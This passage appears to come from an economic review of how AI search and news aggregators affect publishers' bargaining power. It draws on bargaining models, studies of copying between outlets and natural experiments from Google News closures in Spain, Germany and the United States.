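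*When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a model of how AI search erodes the web it draws on, also concludes that a lone publisher's threat to opt out is weak. It suggests that a collective body could bargain for many small publishers, since the search engine's quality would suffer if they all left together. However, such a body needs a way to stop its members from making separate deals. VG Media's members could grant Google free licences, and most did. Spain prevented this by banning publishers from waiving payment, but Google then shut down its news service there.

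### How an aggregator changes what newspapers cover

The bargaining examples treat the articles as fixed. But outlets decide what to report, and they can become harder to replace by covering what others don't. Jeon and Nasr (2014) modelled this decision in a market with an aggregator like Google News in *News Aggregators and Competition Among Newspapers on the Internet*.

Two newspapers sit at opposite ends of a political line, with readers spread evenly between them. On each of many issues, a paper publishes either a high-quality article, which takes investigation, or a low-quality one based on agency reports. High-quality articles cost so much that neither paper can write them on more than half the issues. A reader picks one home page, scans it, and clicks only on the high-quality articles. Each paper's advertising revenue is proportional to the time readers spend on its pages.

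Without an aggregator, a newspaper that improves its articles takes readers from its competitor. The competitor then has less reason to pay for good articles, because fewer people would see them. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that higher quality at one newspaper leads to lower quality at the other.

The aggregator writes no articles and links to the better one on each issue. A reader who switches to it finds more good articles, but more of them come from the paper whose politics the reader likes less. If both papers put their effort into the same issues, the aggregator has no more good articles than either paper, and nobody uses it. Each paper can therefore discourage readers from using the aggregator by covering the same issues as its competitor, or encourage them by specialising in different ones. Jeon and Nasr show that one of these two extremes always earns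 more than anything in between.

Suppose there are 100 readers and two papers, each paper covers 40 percent of the issues well, and reading one paper's good articles takes 1.6 times as long as scanning a home page. Without the aggregator, each paper has 50 readers who spend 2.6 units of time each, for a total of 130. Now suppose the papers specialise and 20 readers of each switch to the aggregator. Each paper's remaining 30 readers spend 78 units on it, and all 40 aggregator users click on its good articles and spend 64 units reading them, which raises its total to 142. Each paper loses 20 units on its home page (the business-stealing effect) and gains 32 on its articles (the readership-expansion effect).

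If the good articles took only 0.8 times as long to read as the home page, the same switch would leave the paper with 86 units instead of 90. In general, each paper gains βμ(δμ − 1), where μ is the share of issues it covers well, β measures how readily readers leave their usual paper for better coverage, and δμ is the reading time of its good articles relative to a home page. So, at equal quality, a paper gains from specialising when its good articles take longer to read than the home page.

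When papers specialise in different issues, better work by one can help the other. If the second paper improves its coverage, the aggregator becomes more useful and attracts more readers, who also click on the first paper's best articles. This larger audience for good work gives the first paper more reason to invest in quality. The papers' quality choices become strategic complements, and both end up with higher quality than they would have without the aggregator. Readers gain, but the papers' profits can fall because better articles cost more to produce.

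This helps only partly with the commodity problem. In a more realistic version of the model, some issues attract far more clicks than others. Both newspapers cover the popular ones well, with or without an aggregator, and specialise only in the rest. Many newspapers would therefore still write about the election, and their reports would still be close substitutes. Jeon and Nasr also find that when newspapers compete closely enough, each does best by charging readers nothing. Because Jeon and Nasr left licensing to later work, the newspapers in their model never ask the aggregator for money.

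The claim about quality became more cautious before publication. The 2014 summary said that the aggregator tends to raise quality. In the published version, which has the same title, Nasr Esfahani and Jeon (2016) say this happens only when readership expansion is strong enough compared with business stealing. Jeon told the AEA (2016), the economists' association that published the paper, that it "is an empirical question" which effect dominates. Studies of traffic supported the favourable case, but Jeon warns in a 2018 survey that more traffic need not mean more profit, since a visit to an article usually earns less from advertising than a visit to a home page.

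### Two less favourable models

*Media, Aggregators and the Link Economy* (Dellarocas, Katona and Rand, 2012) models outlets that all cover a single story, which is closer to the commodity case. The aggregator can attract new readers who would otherwise have watched television or done something else, but it keeps the visitors who are satisfied with the headline and snippet. Two equally good outlets gain from the aggregator only if the share of visitors it keeps is below m/(2c + m), where c is the quality of each outlet's report and m is the appeal of everything else people could be doing. If c and m are equal, the outlets lose when the aggregator keeps more than a third of its visitors. If there are no new readers to attract, the outlets always lose.

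The outlets are worse off when they can respond, because they compete for the aggregator's one link by spending more on the story than they would like. Their profits fall as the aggregator gets better at finding the best report. Jeon and Nasr, by contrast, found that a more accurate aggregator tends to help newspapers, because accurate links strengthen the readership-expansion effect. Which result is closer to the truth probably depends on whether outlets are competing over one big story or can each find their own.

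*Aggregators and the News Industry* (Rutt, 2011) models a market in which some readers are loyal to one outlet and will pay for its article, while others use an aggregator to find the best free one. If every outlet published for free, competition for the second group would eliminate profits, so some outlets charge and rely on their loyal readers for revenue. As more people use the aggregator, profits fall, free articles get better and paid ones get worse. Outlets in the model choose at random between a paywall and free publication, and Jeon finds it hard to imagine a company's board doing that. The model still shows how loyal readers protect an outlet whose report is easy to replace, because they do not regard other reports as substitutes.

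### When readers stop clicking

Most of the results that favor publishers in these models depend on readers clicking through to the article. An AI answer often gives readers no reason to click, and *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) treats visits from AI search as more or less gone.

If an AI service in the numerical example attracts the same 40 readers and sends none of them on, each newspaper is left with 30 readers and 78 units of time instead of 130. The newspapers also lose their incentive to specialise, because good coverage of different issues now makes the AI service more attractive and brings them nothing in return. In the two-paper model, each would do best to copy the other's choice of issues. An actual AI service draws on so many outlets that one newspaper could hardly make it less useful by copying, but the newspaper would still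 have lost its reward for specialising. Better work by one paper would also discourage the other again, because it would draw readers to a service that sends none back.

The other two models also have bad outcomes. In the model of Dellarocas and colleagues, all outlets lose once the aggregator keeps nearly every visitor. In Rutt's model, outlets publish free articles only to reach readers who come through the aggregator, so every outlet would charge if those readers stopped coming.

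In Jeon and Nasr's model, a newspaper that leaves a successful aggregator loses visits, so its threat to leave is not credible. A newspaper that gets neither visits nor money from an AI service loses nothing by refusing access to its articles, so its threat to refuse is credible. But that threat gives it no bargaining power if the service can answer from other outlets.

The AI developer could pay papers for the clicks they lose. Each paper in the example lost 20 readers worth 2.6 units each, a total of 52 units. Since 40 people used each paper's work through the AI service, a fee of 1.3 units per user would cover the loss. The developer has reason to pay such a fee for issues that only one paper covers well, but little reason to do so for the election result.

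Some news services have paid publishers instead of sending them visits. Yahoo News showed whole articles under licence, which Jeon gives as the reason it stayed open in Spain when Google News closed. South Korea's two large news portals, Naver and Daum, also pay for articles. In 2015, 59 newspapers supplied both portals, 17 supplied only one and 86 supplied only the other, so each portal could evidently operate without many papers that its competitor carried. But these services needed permission to reproduce the text, and an AI answer that restates the facts in new words may not.

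### Who pays for reporting if common facts are free

Suppose that covering an event costs each outlet 4, that the coverage is worth 100 to the developer, and that outlets have no other income. Under the Shapley formula, ten outlets would get 0.9 each and lose money, so some would stop covering such events. Five outlets would still lose money, at 3.3 each, but four would get 5 each and could continue. Under Bertrand competition, only one outlet could survive, because a second would push the price to zero.

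So the price of common facts rises again once enough outlets have stopped reporting them. Losing some of that coverage would matter little, since ten reporters at one press conference mostly write down the same things. But a second independent report lets readers and AI systems check the first, and a buyer that pays only for new facts pays nothing for that confirmation.

Copying is a more serious problem. If nine outlets rewrite a report that took a tenth outlet eight months, they have almost no costs to recover and no reason to stop. The price stays near zero even though only one outlet did the reporting. Once the copies appear, that outlet has to earn its income from its own readers, and if AI answers draw those readers away, the investigation may not happen.

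Mobius and colleagues have proposed a way round this. Several of them work for Microsoft, which is building a marketplace to pay publishers. The proposed system breaks articles into separate facts and comments and records who published each one and when. For each fact it uses, a developer could then split the payment equally among all the outlets that carried it, pay only the first, or pay more to the outlets whose absence would most weaken the answer.

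All three are versions of the Shapley value. To illustrate the third, suppose an answer is worthless unless it contains two facts, one that three outlets reported and one that only a fourth reported. The fourth outlet is in the same position as the developer in the earlier bargaining example, so it gets three-quarters of the payment. The other three get a twelfth each.

The team tested the rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. Established outlets with large newsrooms received 42 percent of the money under equal division and 46 to 50 percent when only the first outlet was paid. The difference is small considering that a cited news fact had appeared in 22 outlets on average. Paying only the first outlet also moved money from small publishers to a few large ones.

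These rules divide a payment among publishers but do not determine its size. They do not count the developer as a player, so ten outlets with the same fact share all of V and get V/10 each, eleven times the V/110 they get when the developer is included. A publisher offered a payment "based on the Shapley value" should therefore ask which players the calculation includes.

### Low prices from a dominant buyer

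Low prices can come from a dominant buyer, or monopsonist, as well as from competition among sellers. Such a buyer can hold prices down because sellers have nowhere else to go. Singh and Scott Morton make this argument about Google in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*. A US court found in 2024 that Google had held more than 80 percent of the market for general search since at least 2009. In their account, Google uses that position to tie search to AI, so a publisher that wants to appear in search results must also let Google use its pages for AI training and answers.

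Suppose an outlet's exclusive reporting adds 2 to the value of Google's AI answers, and visits from Google Search are worth 10 to the outlet. If the outlet could refuse the AI use alone, it could ask for up to 2. If refusing also means leaving Search, it would lose the 10, so it accepts a price of zero. The reporting's marginal value to Google is 2 in both cases. The low price therefore reflects the outlet's dependence on Search and can't be used to judge whether other outlets could replace its reporting.

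A newspaper could depend less on Search if more readers came to it directly. Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google has made this harder since 2004 by letting advertisers bid on competitors' names. The Wall Street Journal, for example, can buy the top spot when someone searches for "Financial Times", so the Financial Times may have to buy ads on its own name to keep readers who were already looking for it.

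The imbalance extends beyond Google. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) describes a market with a few large buyers and many originators of data, whose weak bargaining power leads to one-off buy-outs. Only six of the 73 deals it lists mention sharing revenue with contributors. Having few buyers matters less for articles than for wheat, though. A second buyer helps a farmer because the two buyers must compete for the same grain, but two developers can license the same article without competing for it. They would bid against each other only for exclusive rights, and according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, most data licences are non-exclusive.

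The most useful remedy therefore depends on what an outlet reports. Singh and Scott Morton would first let publishers refuse AI uses separately from search. An outlet with exclusive reporting could then hold out for some of its 2 units, but an outlet with only common facts would gain nothing, because Google could drop it and use the others. For such outlets, the more useful remedies on Singh and Scott Morton's list are limited collective bargaining and a price set by a court or regulator. Collective bargaining would make the outlets a single seller facing a single buyer, as in the last row of the table, where they share half of V.

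Both explanations can be true at once, but they predict different patterns of payment. If news is a commodity, every developer that needs permission, including Google, should pay outlets with a lot of exclusive reporting and pay very little to outlets with only common coverage. If Google's dominance is the main cause, even outlets with exclusive reporting should get little from Google for AI uses, but they should do better with developers that have no search traffic to withhold. The French competition authority found that Google had imposed a price of zero on all publishers, whatever they had to offer, which fits the second pattern better.

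## Text comparisons: how much of the news is the same from outlet to outlet

The price an outlet can charge depends on how much of its reporting an AI developer can also find elsewhere. Researchers have measured this by comparing articles from different outlets, which can overlap in several ways. Two outlets can publish the same words because one copied the other or both reprinted a news agency's story. One outlet can restate the other's facts in new words. Or each can send its own reporter to the same event.

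The argument that news is a commodity is strongest when outlets report the same event independently, because if one outlet closes, the others' reports remain. It is weaker when outlets restate facts from another outlet's story, because every version depends on that first report. Copied wording shows only that a reprint adds nothing to a collection that already has the text. Reprinting doesn't create competing sellers, because the same agency or newspaper owns the text on every site.

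### Copying in French online news

The most thorough measurement comes from France. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything that 86 news outlets, including local dailies, television channels and the agency AFP, published online in 2013. With Reuters' French reports, this came to 2.5 million documents.

Cagé and colleagues first sorted the documents by event. Their software turned each document into a list of numbers that gave the most weight to words that were frequent in that document but rare in others, such as the names of people and places. It grouped documents with similar lists and closed a group when a day had passed without a new document. The researchers kept only groups of more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left 25,215 events. The average event had 34 documents from 15 outlets.

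A second program compared each document with every earlier one about the same event and marked any shared passage of at least 100 characters. By this count, only 32.6 percent of the text was original. Outlets had copied the rest from an agency, a competitor or their own earlier articles. The median article was 14 percent original, and about one in five was entirely original.

According to the paper's abstract, only 33 percent of online content is original, but this figure covers only the articles that the software assigned to an event. Those articles held 40 percent of all the text, so the copying that the software found amounts to about 27 percent of everything the outlets published, or about 33 percent if smaller events are included. Most of what French outlets put online in 2013 was therefore not a word-for-word copy of another report on the same event.

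Much of the copying was also licensed, since AFP's customers pay to reprint its reports. When Cagé and colleagues excluded agency text, 69 percent of the rest was original. Competitors usually took only part of an article. When a newspaper or broadcaster broke a story, other outlets reproduced on average a quarter of its first article. A developer without access to that outlet would probably find more of its facts than its wording in other outlets, but the software can't measure this because it doesn't count reworded text.

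In half of the events, a second outlet published the story within 22 minutes of the first, and in a quarter of them within about four minutes. Agency reports spread fastest, partly because some sites posted them automatically. A chatbot that answers questions about current events therefore often has to rely on the first outlet for less than half an hour, and a lead that short has no value for pretraining.

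### Whether readers prefer the original

French readers seem not to have treated news as a commodity. Cagé and colleagues had no reader counts for individual articles, so they used Facebook and Twitter shares, which they converted into estimated readers using five months of data from Le Monde. They compared articles about the same event, controlling for outlet and date, and found that an article with 50 percentage points more original text had about 40 percent more Facebook shares, 17 percent more Twitter shares and an estimated 45 percent more readers. Original text made up a third of event coverage but between 45 and 61 percent of what people read.

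This is a correlation, and articles with more original text may also have been better written or had better pictures. Still, the pattern fits a preference for original articles. The gain in Facebook shares was larger for outlets whose readers also used many other news sites and so could easily switch. It was smaller for sport (27 percent), where a football result is about the same in every outlet, than for crime (49 percent).

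News could be close to a commodity for developers even though it isn't one for readers, so readers' preferences don't settle what a developer would pay. A developer that wants facts for grounding has no use for the photographs and related links that, according to Cagé and colleagues, make an original better than its copies.

### Who supplied the facts

Software that looks for shared wording misses a good deal of copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 percent of them. That figure is a minimum, partly because the sample left out most of the collection it came from. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, the paper's detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

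Journalists also reword the text they reuse. *Rewrite the News* (2026) matched 1,087 pairs of sentences between the Slovenian news agency STA and foreign agencies, and found that reuse was rarely literal and often involved paraphrase or summary. In the French data, competitors often cited the investigative site Mediapart as a source, but it was not among the outlets they copied most. Cagé and colleagues suggest that other outlets had to reformulate Mediapart's articles because they were so long.

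Finding out who supplied the facts requires reading the articles, as Pew Research Center's *How News Happens* (2010) did for local news in Baltimore during one week of July 2009. Pew identified 53 local outlets, followed six major stories from one to the next, and found that eight out of ten articles only repeated or repackaged what others had already published. Of the articles that contained something new, newspapers produced 61 percent, television stations 28 percent, and blogs and other new online outlets 4 percent.

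The outlets published 78 pieces on juvenile justice that week, but the Baltimore Sun and one television station, WBAL, did almost all of the reporting. A developer could have dropped most of the other outlets without losing a fact. It could probably have dropped the Sun as well once the others had repeated its findings, but they would have had much less to repeat if the Sun had never done the reporting.

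Copies can also be out of date. A small website reported that Maryland's transit agency planned to put listening devices on buses, and no other outlet covered the story for days. When a Sun reporter picked it up, the agency dropped the plan within hours. Ten of the 14 local articles about the plan appeared after that and still described it as under consideration, so a chatbot that followed the majority of these articles would have been wrong.

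The Baltimore study covers one city and one week, long before AI answers, but British research reached a similar conclusion. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues searched for the agency reports and press releases behind 2,207 domestic news stories that five national newspapers published over two weeks in 2006. They found that 30 percent of the stories reproduced agency reports or other media almost directly, and another 19 percent relied mainly on them. Press releases and other publicity supplied all or most of the content in 19 percent of the stories, some of which are also counted in the agency figures. Altogether, 60 percent of the stories came wholly or mainly from ready-made material.

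The newspapers credited an agency for only 1 percent of stories and put a named journalist on 72 percent. A count of bylines would have greatly overstated how many people did the reporting. The newspapers included The Times and The Guardian, where Lewis and colleagues expected less use of agency copy than elsewhere.

None of these studies counts how many outlets reported each event independently, and the strongest version of the commodity argument depends on that number. The best indirect evidence is where stories begin. In France, 84.5 percent of the events started from information that was already public, such as a government announcement, a company statement or a football match. In Baltimore, government officials initiated 63 percent of the coverage and the press only 14 percent. Several outlets could have covered such events for themselves, and a developer could sometimes use the press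 release directly, so the commodity argument looks sound for this large part of the news.

A second report can confirm the first only if it is independent, but a language model may treat a copy as confirmation too. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6 percent of the claims when shown one report and 71 percent when shown three identical reports from different outlets. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less affected, and accepted none of the claims when given a note that all the reports came from one source.

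Both models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But in a simulation with four models, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of copies. Acceptance of the copied lies then fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average. An extra copy can therefore have negative value for a developer.

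### Who owns the copies

Copying weakens an outlet's bargaining position only if the copies belong to a competitor, and often they don't. Metales and colleagues labelled a sample of 150 matching pairs and judged 123 to be real copies. Of these, 52 came from agency reports, 40 were shared between titles with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated material. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the researchers checked many of them and almost always agreed on whether a pair was a real copy.

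A chain that prints one article in ten newspapers is still one seller, so a developer that needs permission to use the wording can't make those newspapers compete with each other. Its only alternative is to find an outlet outside the chain that has the same facts.

Owners influence which events their outlets cover as well as which texts those outlets share. In *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared which events 1,364 US news sites covered from 2018 to 2026. The choices of two sites with the same owner had about 20 times as much in common as expected if ownership made no difference. But even when two sites shared both an owner and a broadcast network, knowing which events one had covered typically removed only 12 percent of the uncertainty about the other's choices.

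This is weaker evidence against the commodity argument than it seems, because a developer needs only one of the other 1,363 sites to have covered an event, not a particular one. Carragher and Carley also found more overlap when they compared larger groups. Their database divides the news into very small events, which probably makes sites look more different than they would to a reader.

Takeovers make coverage more alike. Within six months, 54 percent of acquired outlets had a lasting fall in the study's measure of editorial independence, compared with 26 percent of similar outlets that were not acquired. This weakens publishers' bargaining power because the new owner's outlets become easier to replace with one another. But takeovers also strengthen it, because they leave fewer separate sellers and an owner with many outlets can withdraw all of them at once.

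### News that few outlets duplicate

Local news is the clearest exception to the commodity argument. In France, only 20 percent of what local newspapers published was about events in the study, compared with more than half for national newspapers, radio and television. The rest was mostly about local affairs that neither national outlets nor other local papers covered, so it can be hard to replace. But when local papers wrote about events that other outlets also covered, they copied more than other kinds of outlet and relied heavily on the agencies, so their coverage of national politics can be easy to replace.

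Cagé and colleagues found that 7 percent of events began with an outlet's own reporting, and only 1.3 percent with an investigation. Both figures leave out exclusives that got little follow-up coverage, because the researchers counted an event only if more than ten documents covered it.

Specialist outlets also publish a lot that others don't. In Baltimore, newspapers on business and law produced 13 percent of the articles with new information. In France, small titles with a distinct point of view, such as Le Monde diplomatique, took almost nothing from news agencies or competitors, and relatively few of their articles covered events that other outlets also covered.

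An article that only one outlet has may still attract few readers. Articles outside the shared events had about half as many social media shares as those inside them, and Le Monde diplomatique had around 28,000 visits a day, compared with 2.9 million for Le Monde. The only report on a village budget has no substitute, but it has little marginal value for grounding if no user ever asks about it. As the economic models suggest, specialising raises an outlet's price only where there is demand for what it covers.

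There are also fewer people who could be first to report a story. On the sites that Carragher and Carley followed, the monthly count of bylined authors, summed across outlets, fell from 157,000 in March 2018 to 38,000 in September 2026. Gaps in the database may explain part of the fall, but the count closely tracked official figures for newspaper employment.

### How much news was in older training collections

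Publishers have also tried to show their importance to AI by counting how much of their work developers used. The News/Media Alliance's *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis* (2023) compared curated training collections, which leave out much of the web, with Common Crawl, which is far less selective. The curated collections gave publishers' content between 5 and almost 100 times as much weight as Common Crawl did. The paper also reported that news and digital media ranked third among all categories of sources in C4, a collection that Google used, and that half of C4's ten largest sites were news outlets.

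The digital publisher Ziff Davis did a similar count a year later. Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024) reports that 15 publishers supplied nearly 10 percent of the web addresses in an open-source copy of the collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, says that across the four collections studied, the share of high-quality publishers rose significantly as the collections became more curated. The study measured quality with a search-marketing score for a website's prominence, which doesn't show how much a model learns from the site.

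Both counts come from organisations that want developers to pay, and both describe past training data. GPT-2 dates from 2019. Even in 2023, many developers did not disclose their training data, so outsiders could not be certain what was in it (Fortune, 2023). The counts still make it hard to argue that developers had no interest in news, and they are consistent with the publishers' allegation that OpenAI chose its sources for quality.

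A source can be heavily used and still be replaceable. Suppose news makes up 1 percent of a general web crawl and 10 percent of a curated collection. The difference shows that whoever built the collection preferred news to the average web page, which might be spam or a shop listing. It doesn't show whether other good text would have worked as well in place of the news.

The Ziff Davis figure is also a much better measure of publishers as a group than of any one publisher. If 15 publishers supply 10 percent of the addresses, the average publisher supplies less than 0.7 percent. Counting addresses can also miss a publisher's text on other people's sites. Researchers have found New York Times articles republished on such sites in a filtered collection, so removing a publisher's own site doesn't always remove its work.

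Developers mostly chose these pages when they expected to pay nothing for them. When text is free, it makes sense to include any that improves a model even slightly. The counts therefore can't show how much news developers would have bought if they had had to pay, or whether they would have chosen other text instead.

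## Natural experiments: what happened when articles left Google News

Comparing articles shows what a developer could find at other outlets, but not how readers behave when an outlet or a whole aggregator disappears. Researchers can't make Google drop newspapers to find out, so they study natural experiments, which are changes made for other reasons that affected some readers or outlets but not others. Google's disputes with publishers have produced several.

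A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because news reading rises and falls with events. Suppose visits to Spanish news sites fall from 100 to 95 after Google News closes in Spain, while visits to news sites in France, where it stays open, rise from 100 to 105. Spanish visits fell by 5 when they would probably have risen by 5, so the estimated effect of the closure is a loss of 10. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if Spanish visits would otherwise have changed as French ones did.

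In Spain, readers lost the aggregator while every outlet kept publishing. In Germany and the United States, the aggregators stayed open but some suppliers left them, which is closer to one publisher refusing an AI developer.

### Spain: the whole aggregator closes

In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) tracked browsing in Spain from October 2014 to March 2015. From about 158,000 regular desktop users of Microsoft products who had agreed to let their data be used for research, they studied 2,317 who had used Google News before it closed there on 16 December 2014.

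Athey and colleagues matched each Google News user with a similar reader who had not used it, and called these matched readers a synthetic control group. They matched people on what they read from 7 January 2015, three weeks after the closure, when neither group had Google News. Researchers usually match people on their behaviour before an event, but before this closure only one group was using Google News, so two people could have read the same news and still had different tastes. If two people read the same news when neither had Google News, an earlier gap in their reading was probably due to Google News.

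By this measure, the closure cut Google News users' overall news reading by about 20 percent and their page views on publishers' own sites by about 10 percent. The first figure is larger because it includes the Google News home page, where many people read only the headlines and snippets. According to Benton's *Local News Consumption*, fewer than half of the views of that page led to a visit to an online newspaper.

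The study found both effects that economists had predicted, readership expansion and business stealing. While Google News was open, its users opened about 29 percent more articles than their lookalikes but viewed publishers' home pages about 9 percent less. These figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small but understate large gains. Readership expansion was therefore larger than business stealing. Google News users also spent more time on publishers' sites, so the extra visits were not all brief.

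The gains went to smaller publishers. Publishers outside the 20 largest had about 26 percent more page views and 45 percent more article views from these readers while Google News was open. The 20 largest had about the same number of page views either way, but with Google News, more of those views were of articles and fewer were of home pages, which are more lucrative. A large newspaper could therefore lose money because of Google News without losing page views. This may help explain why the bigger newspapers were the main supporters of the Spanish fee.

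Google News also spread its users across more outlets. Athey and colleagues calculated an index that equals 1 when a reader gets everything on a topic from one outlet. For news about Catalan independence, the index averaged 0.80 when people went directly to news sites and 0.53 when they came through Google News. Readers seem to care less about who wrote an article when an aggregator has picked it for them. This is what publishers mean when they complain that aggregators turn news into a commodity.

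### Which news readers could not replace

If news were a commodity for readers, Google News users should have found the same news elsewhere after the closure. They managed this for some kinds of news but not for others. Athey and colleagues sorted articles into about 300 topics by comparing them with Spanish Wikipedia entries. They then estimated how much each of five characteristics added to the fall in reading:

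| Kind of news | Additional fall in reading, approximate percent |
|---|---|
| Topics that a reader's usual outlets covered less than other outlets did | 30 |
| Breaking news | 22 |
| Hard news (anything except sport and celebrities) | 14 |
| The five most popular topics | 6 |
| Topics with a larger share of readers than of articles across all outlets | 1 (not statistically significant) |

The first two characteristics had the largest effects, and reading fell most for news that had both. Reading of breaking news on topics that a person's usual outlets neglected fell by almost 70 percent, while reading of older news on topics that those outlets covered well fell by less than 20 percent. In the first two hours after publication, readers replaced almost none of the news on neglected topics that they had found through Google News.

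This is weaker evidence against the commodity argument than it looks, because the articles were all still online. A reader whose newspaper had little about banking could have gone to a business site. The last row of the table also suggests that the problem was finding articles, since topics in short supply across all outlets were no harder to replace than others. An AI service that searches many outlets at once can fill a gap in one newspaper's coverage from another. A developer may therefore find it easy to replace news that these readers could not, as long as enough outlets give it access.

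The study's data are limited to Microsoft users, who did less than half of the news browsing on PCs, and leave out phones. The matching was imperfect, and it assumes that using Google News left people with no lasting habits. But the results barely changed when Athey and colleagues started the matching period two weeks later, which gave old habits more time to fade.

### How many visits Spanish outlets lost

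Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, studied the same closure using estimates of each site's total visits from SimilarWeb, a web-measurement company. They compared Spanish outlets with French ones and concluded that the closure reduced daily visits by 11 percent. The later journal version puts the fall at 8 to 14 percent.

The 2016 version breaks the fall down by type of outlet:

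- Visits fell by about 8 percent at national outlets and 9 percent at regional ones.
- They fell by 17 percent at sports outlets and 26 percent at Catalan-language outlets.
- Business outlets had no significant fall.
- The lower-ranked half of outlets lost more (about 13 percent) than the higher-ranked half (about 8 percent).

Later results differed slightly. In VoxEU's *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, Calzada and Gil reported that sports and regional outlets lost the most and national outlets lost little. They attributed this to casual readers, who come for a particular story and have no loyalty to the outlet. A sports site may attract many of these readers because a match report is easy to replace. Regional reporting can be hard to replace, but people elsewhere may not know the newspaper exists.

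Calzada and Gil also had advertising data from ARCE Media, a Spanish consultancy. Advertising revenue and the frequency of advertisements fell after the closure. The effect was weaker on front pages than on content pages, which received most of the visits from aggregators.

Athey and colleagues treat Calzada and Gil's 11 percent estimate as confirmation of their own 10 percent. But the 10 percent is for people who had used Google News, while the 11 percent is for all visitors, most of whom probably had not. The fall among all visitors should have been much smaller than the fall among Google News users.

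Other SimilarWeb figures raise the same doubt. Search Engine Journal reported that about 30 percent of desktop visits to Spanish news and media sites between January and November 2014 came from search, and that almost 3 percent of those search visits, or less than 1 percent of all visits, came from news search. Losing Google News could have reduced outlets' visits by 8 to 14 percent only if Google News had also brought them many readers indirectly.

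Calzada and Gil suggest that the closure of Google News in Spain also reduced direct visits to outlets, because people discovered outlets through Google News and later returned to them directly. In their data, direct visits fell by 14 percent after the closure, visits from search by 12 percent, and visits from social media and links on other sites by similar amounts. Such similar falls could also mean that interest in news weakened in Spain relative to France for reasons unrelated to Google. For example, the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo came three weeks after the closure and sent many people in France to news sites. Calzada and Gil adjusted for the attack in some of their estimates. Their simplest comparison gave a fall of about 20 percent, which shrank to 11 percent when they allowed for a separate French trend.

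Athey and colleagues, who tracked individual users, found that Google News users went directly to news sites more often after the closure. The closure probably did reduce visits to Spanish outlets, especially smaller ones, but a loss of 8 to 14 percent of all visits seems too high.

### Germany: some outlets leave and their competitors stay

The journal version of Calzada and Gil's study also covers the two weeks in 2014 when Google withheld snippets from German outlets that had refused it a free licence. Visits to Axel Springer's outlets fell by 8 percent, but there was no significant effect across all the outlets that had opted out.

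Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, had estimated the loss at nearly 40 percent of traffic and almost 80 percent of visits from Google News, according to Calzada and Gil. The measured fall in total visits was much smaller, but it may understate the loss at the sites involved, because the 2016 version counts ten outlets as Axel Springer's and the company withheld its licence for only four sites. Calzada and Gil also could not tell whether people had stopped clicking or had clicked on a competitor's fuller result instead. Only clicks on competitors would show that readers treated other outlets as substitutes.

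A longer removal had even less effect, making no measurable difference on average to news outlets' visits. In August 2014, three smaller German aggregators, GMX, Web.de and T-Online, removed VG Media's members. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) compared 57 local news outlets that the aggregators removed with 83 that they kept. It used audited visit counts from the 18 months before the German copyright law passed in March 2013 and the 18 months after the removal.

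This average combines lost visits at larger outlets and those that covered a wide range of subjects with apparent gains at the smallest. The median outlet lost less than 1 percent. Meyer and colleagues explain that readers who see many headlines on one page choose names they recognise, so well-known outlets take readers from lesser-known ones.

In Spain, by contrast, smaller publishers benefited most from the aggregator. The two results may be compatible, because Meyer and colleagues studied only local outlets, and even a large local newspaper is small compared with the biggest Spanish publishers. Readers could still find the German outlets through Google, which probably kept the losses low. The data also span more than three years, so other changes may have affected one group and not the other.

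What a threat to leave is worth also depends on what the aggregator would lose, and neither German study measured that.

### The United States: a news agency leaves

In *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) measured what Google News lost during the weeks from late December 2009 when it hosted no new AP reports. Yahoo News kept its AP reports throughout, so its users served as the comparison group.

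Google News did not lose visitors. Its visits rose from 78.2 million in December to 79.4 million in January, while visits to Yahoo News fell slightly, from 267.6 million to 262.7 million. Google searches for the two services showed no sign of a shift either.

Chiou and Tucker take this as evidence that people were not using Google News just to scan headlines and extracts. If they had been, they should have left when its quality fell. This reasoning assumes that other suppliers' articles were not close substitutes for AP's. If they were, readers had no reason to leave, and steady visits are what we would expect if news is a commodity. A service that could do without an agency as large as AP could probably do without most individual newspapers too. But readers may not have noticed the change in so few weeks, and many news sites still published AP reports.

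News sites, on the other hand, seem to have lost visits. Chiou and Tucker used data from Hitwise, a company that tracked which sites people visited next. After AP's reports disappeared, the odds that a Google News user went on to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28 percent, relative to Yahoo News. A short AP report seems to have made people want to read more about the story. If readers had been using AP's hosted reports in place of newspaper articles, the removal should have sent more of them to newspapers. The losses were larger for news sites that carried more AP reports and for those that focused on local or national news.

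The 28 percent estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The odds nearly doubled once AP's reports were fully back in October 2010, which supports the finding, but the returning reports may also have had unusually prominent positions on the page.

Chiou and Tucker convert the 28 percent fall in the odds into about 110 million fewer visits a month, assuming that Google News sent out a billion clicks a month and that 40 percent went to US news sites. But the odds are the ratio of news visits to other visits, so a 28 percent fall in the odds means a smaller percentage fall in news visits. With the same assumptions, and if the total number of clicks did not change, the loss would be about 76 million visits a month.

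### When Google News added local links

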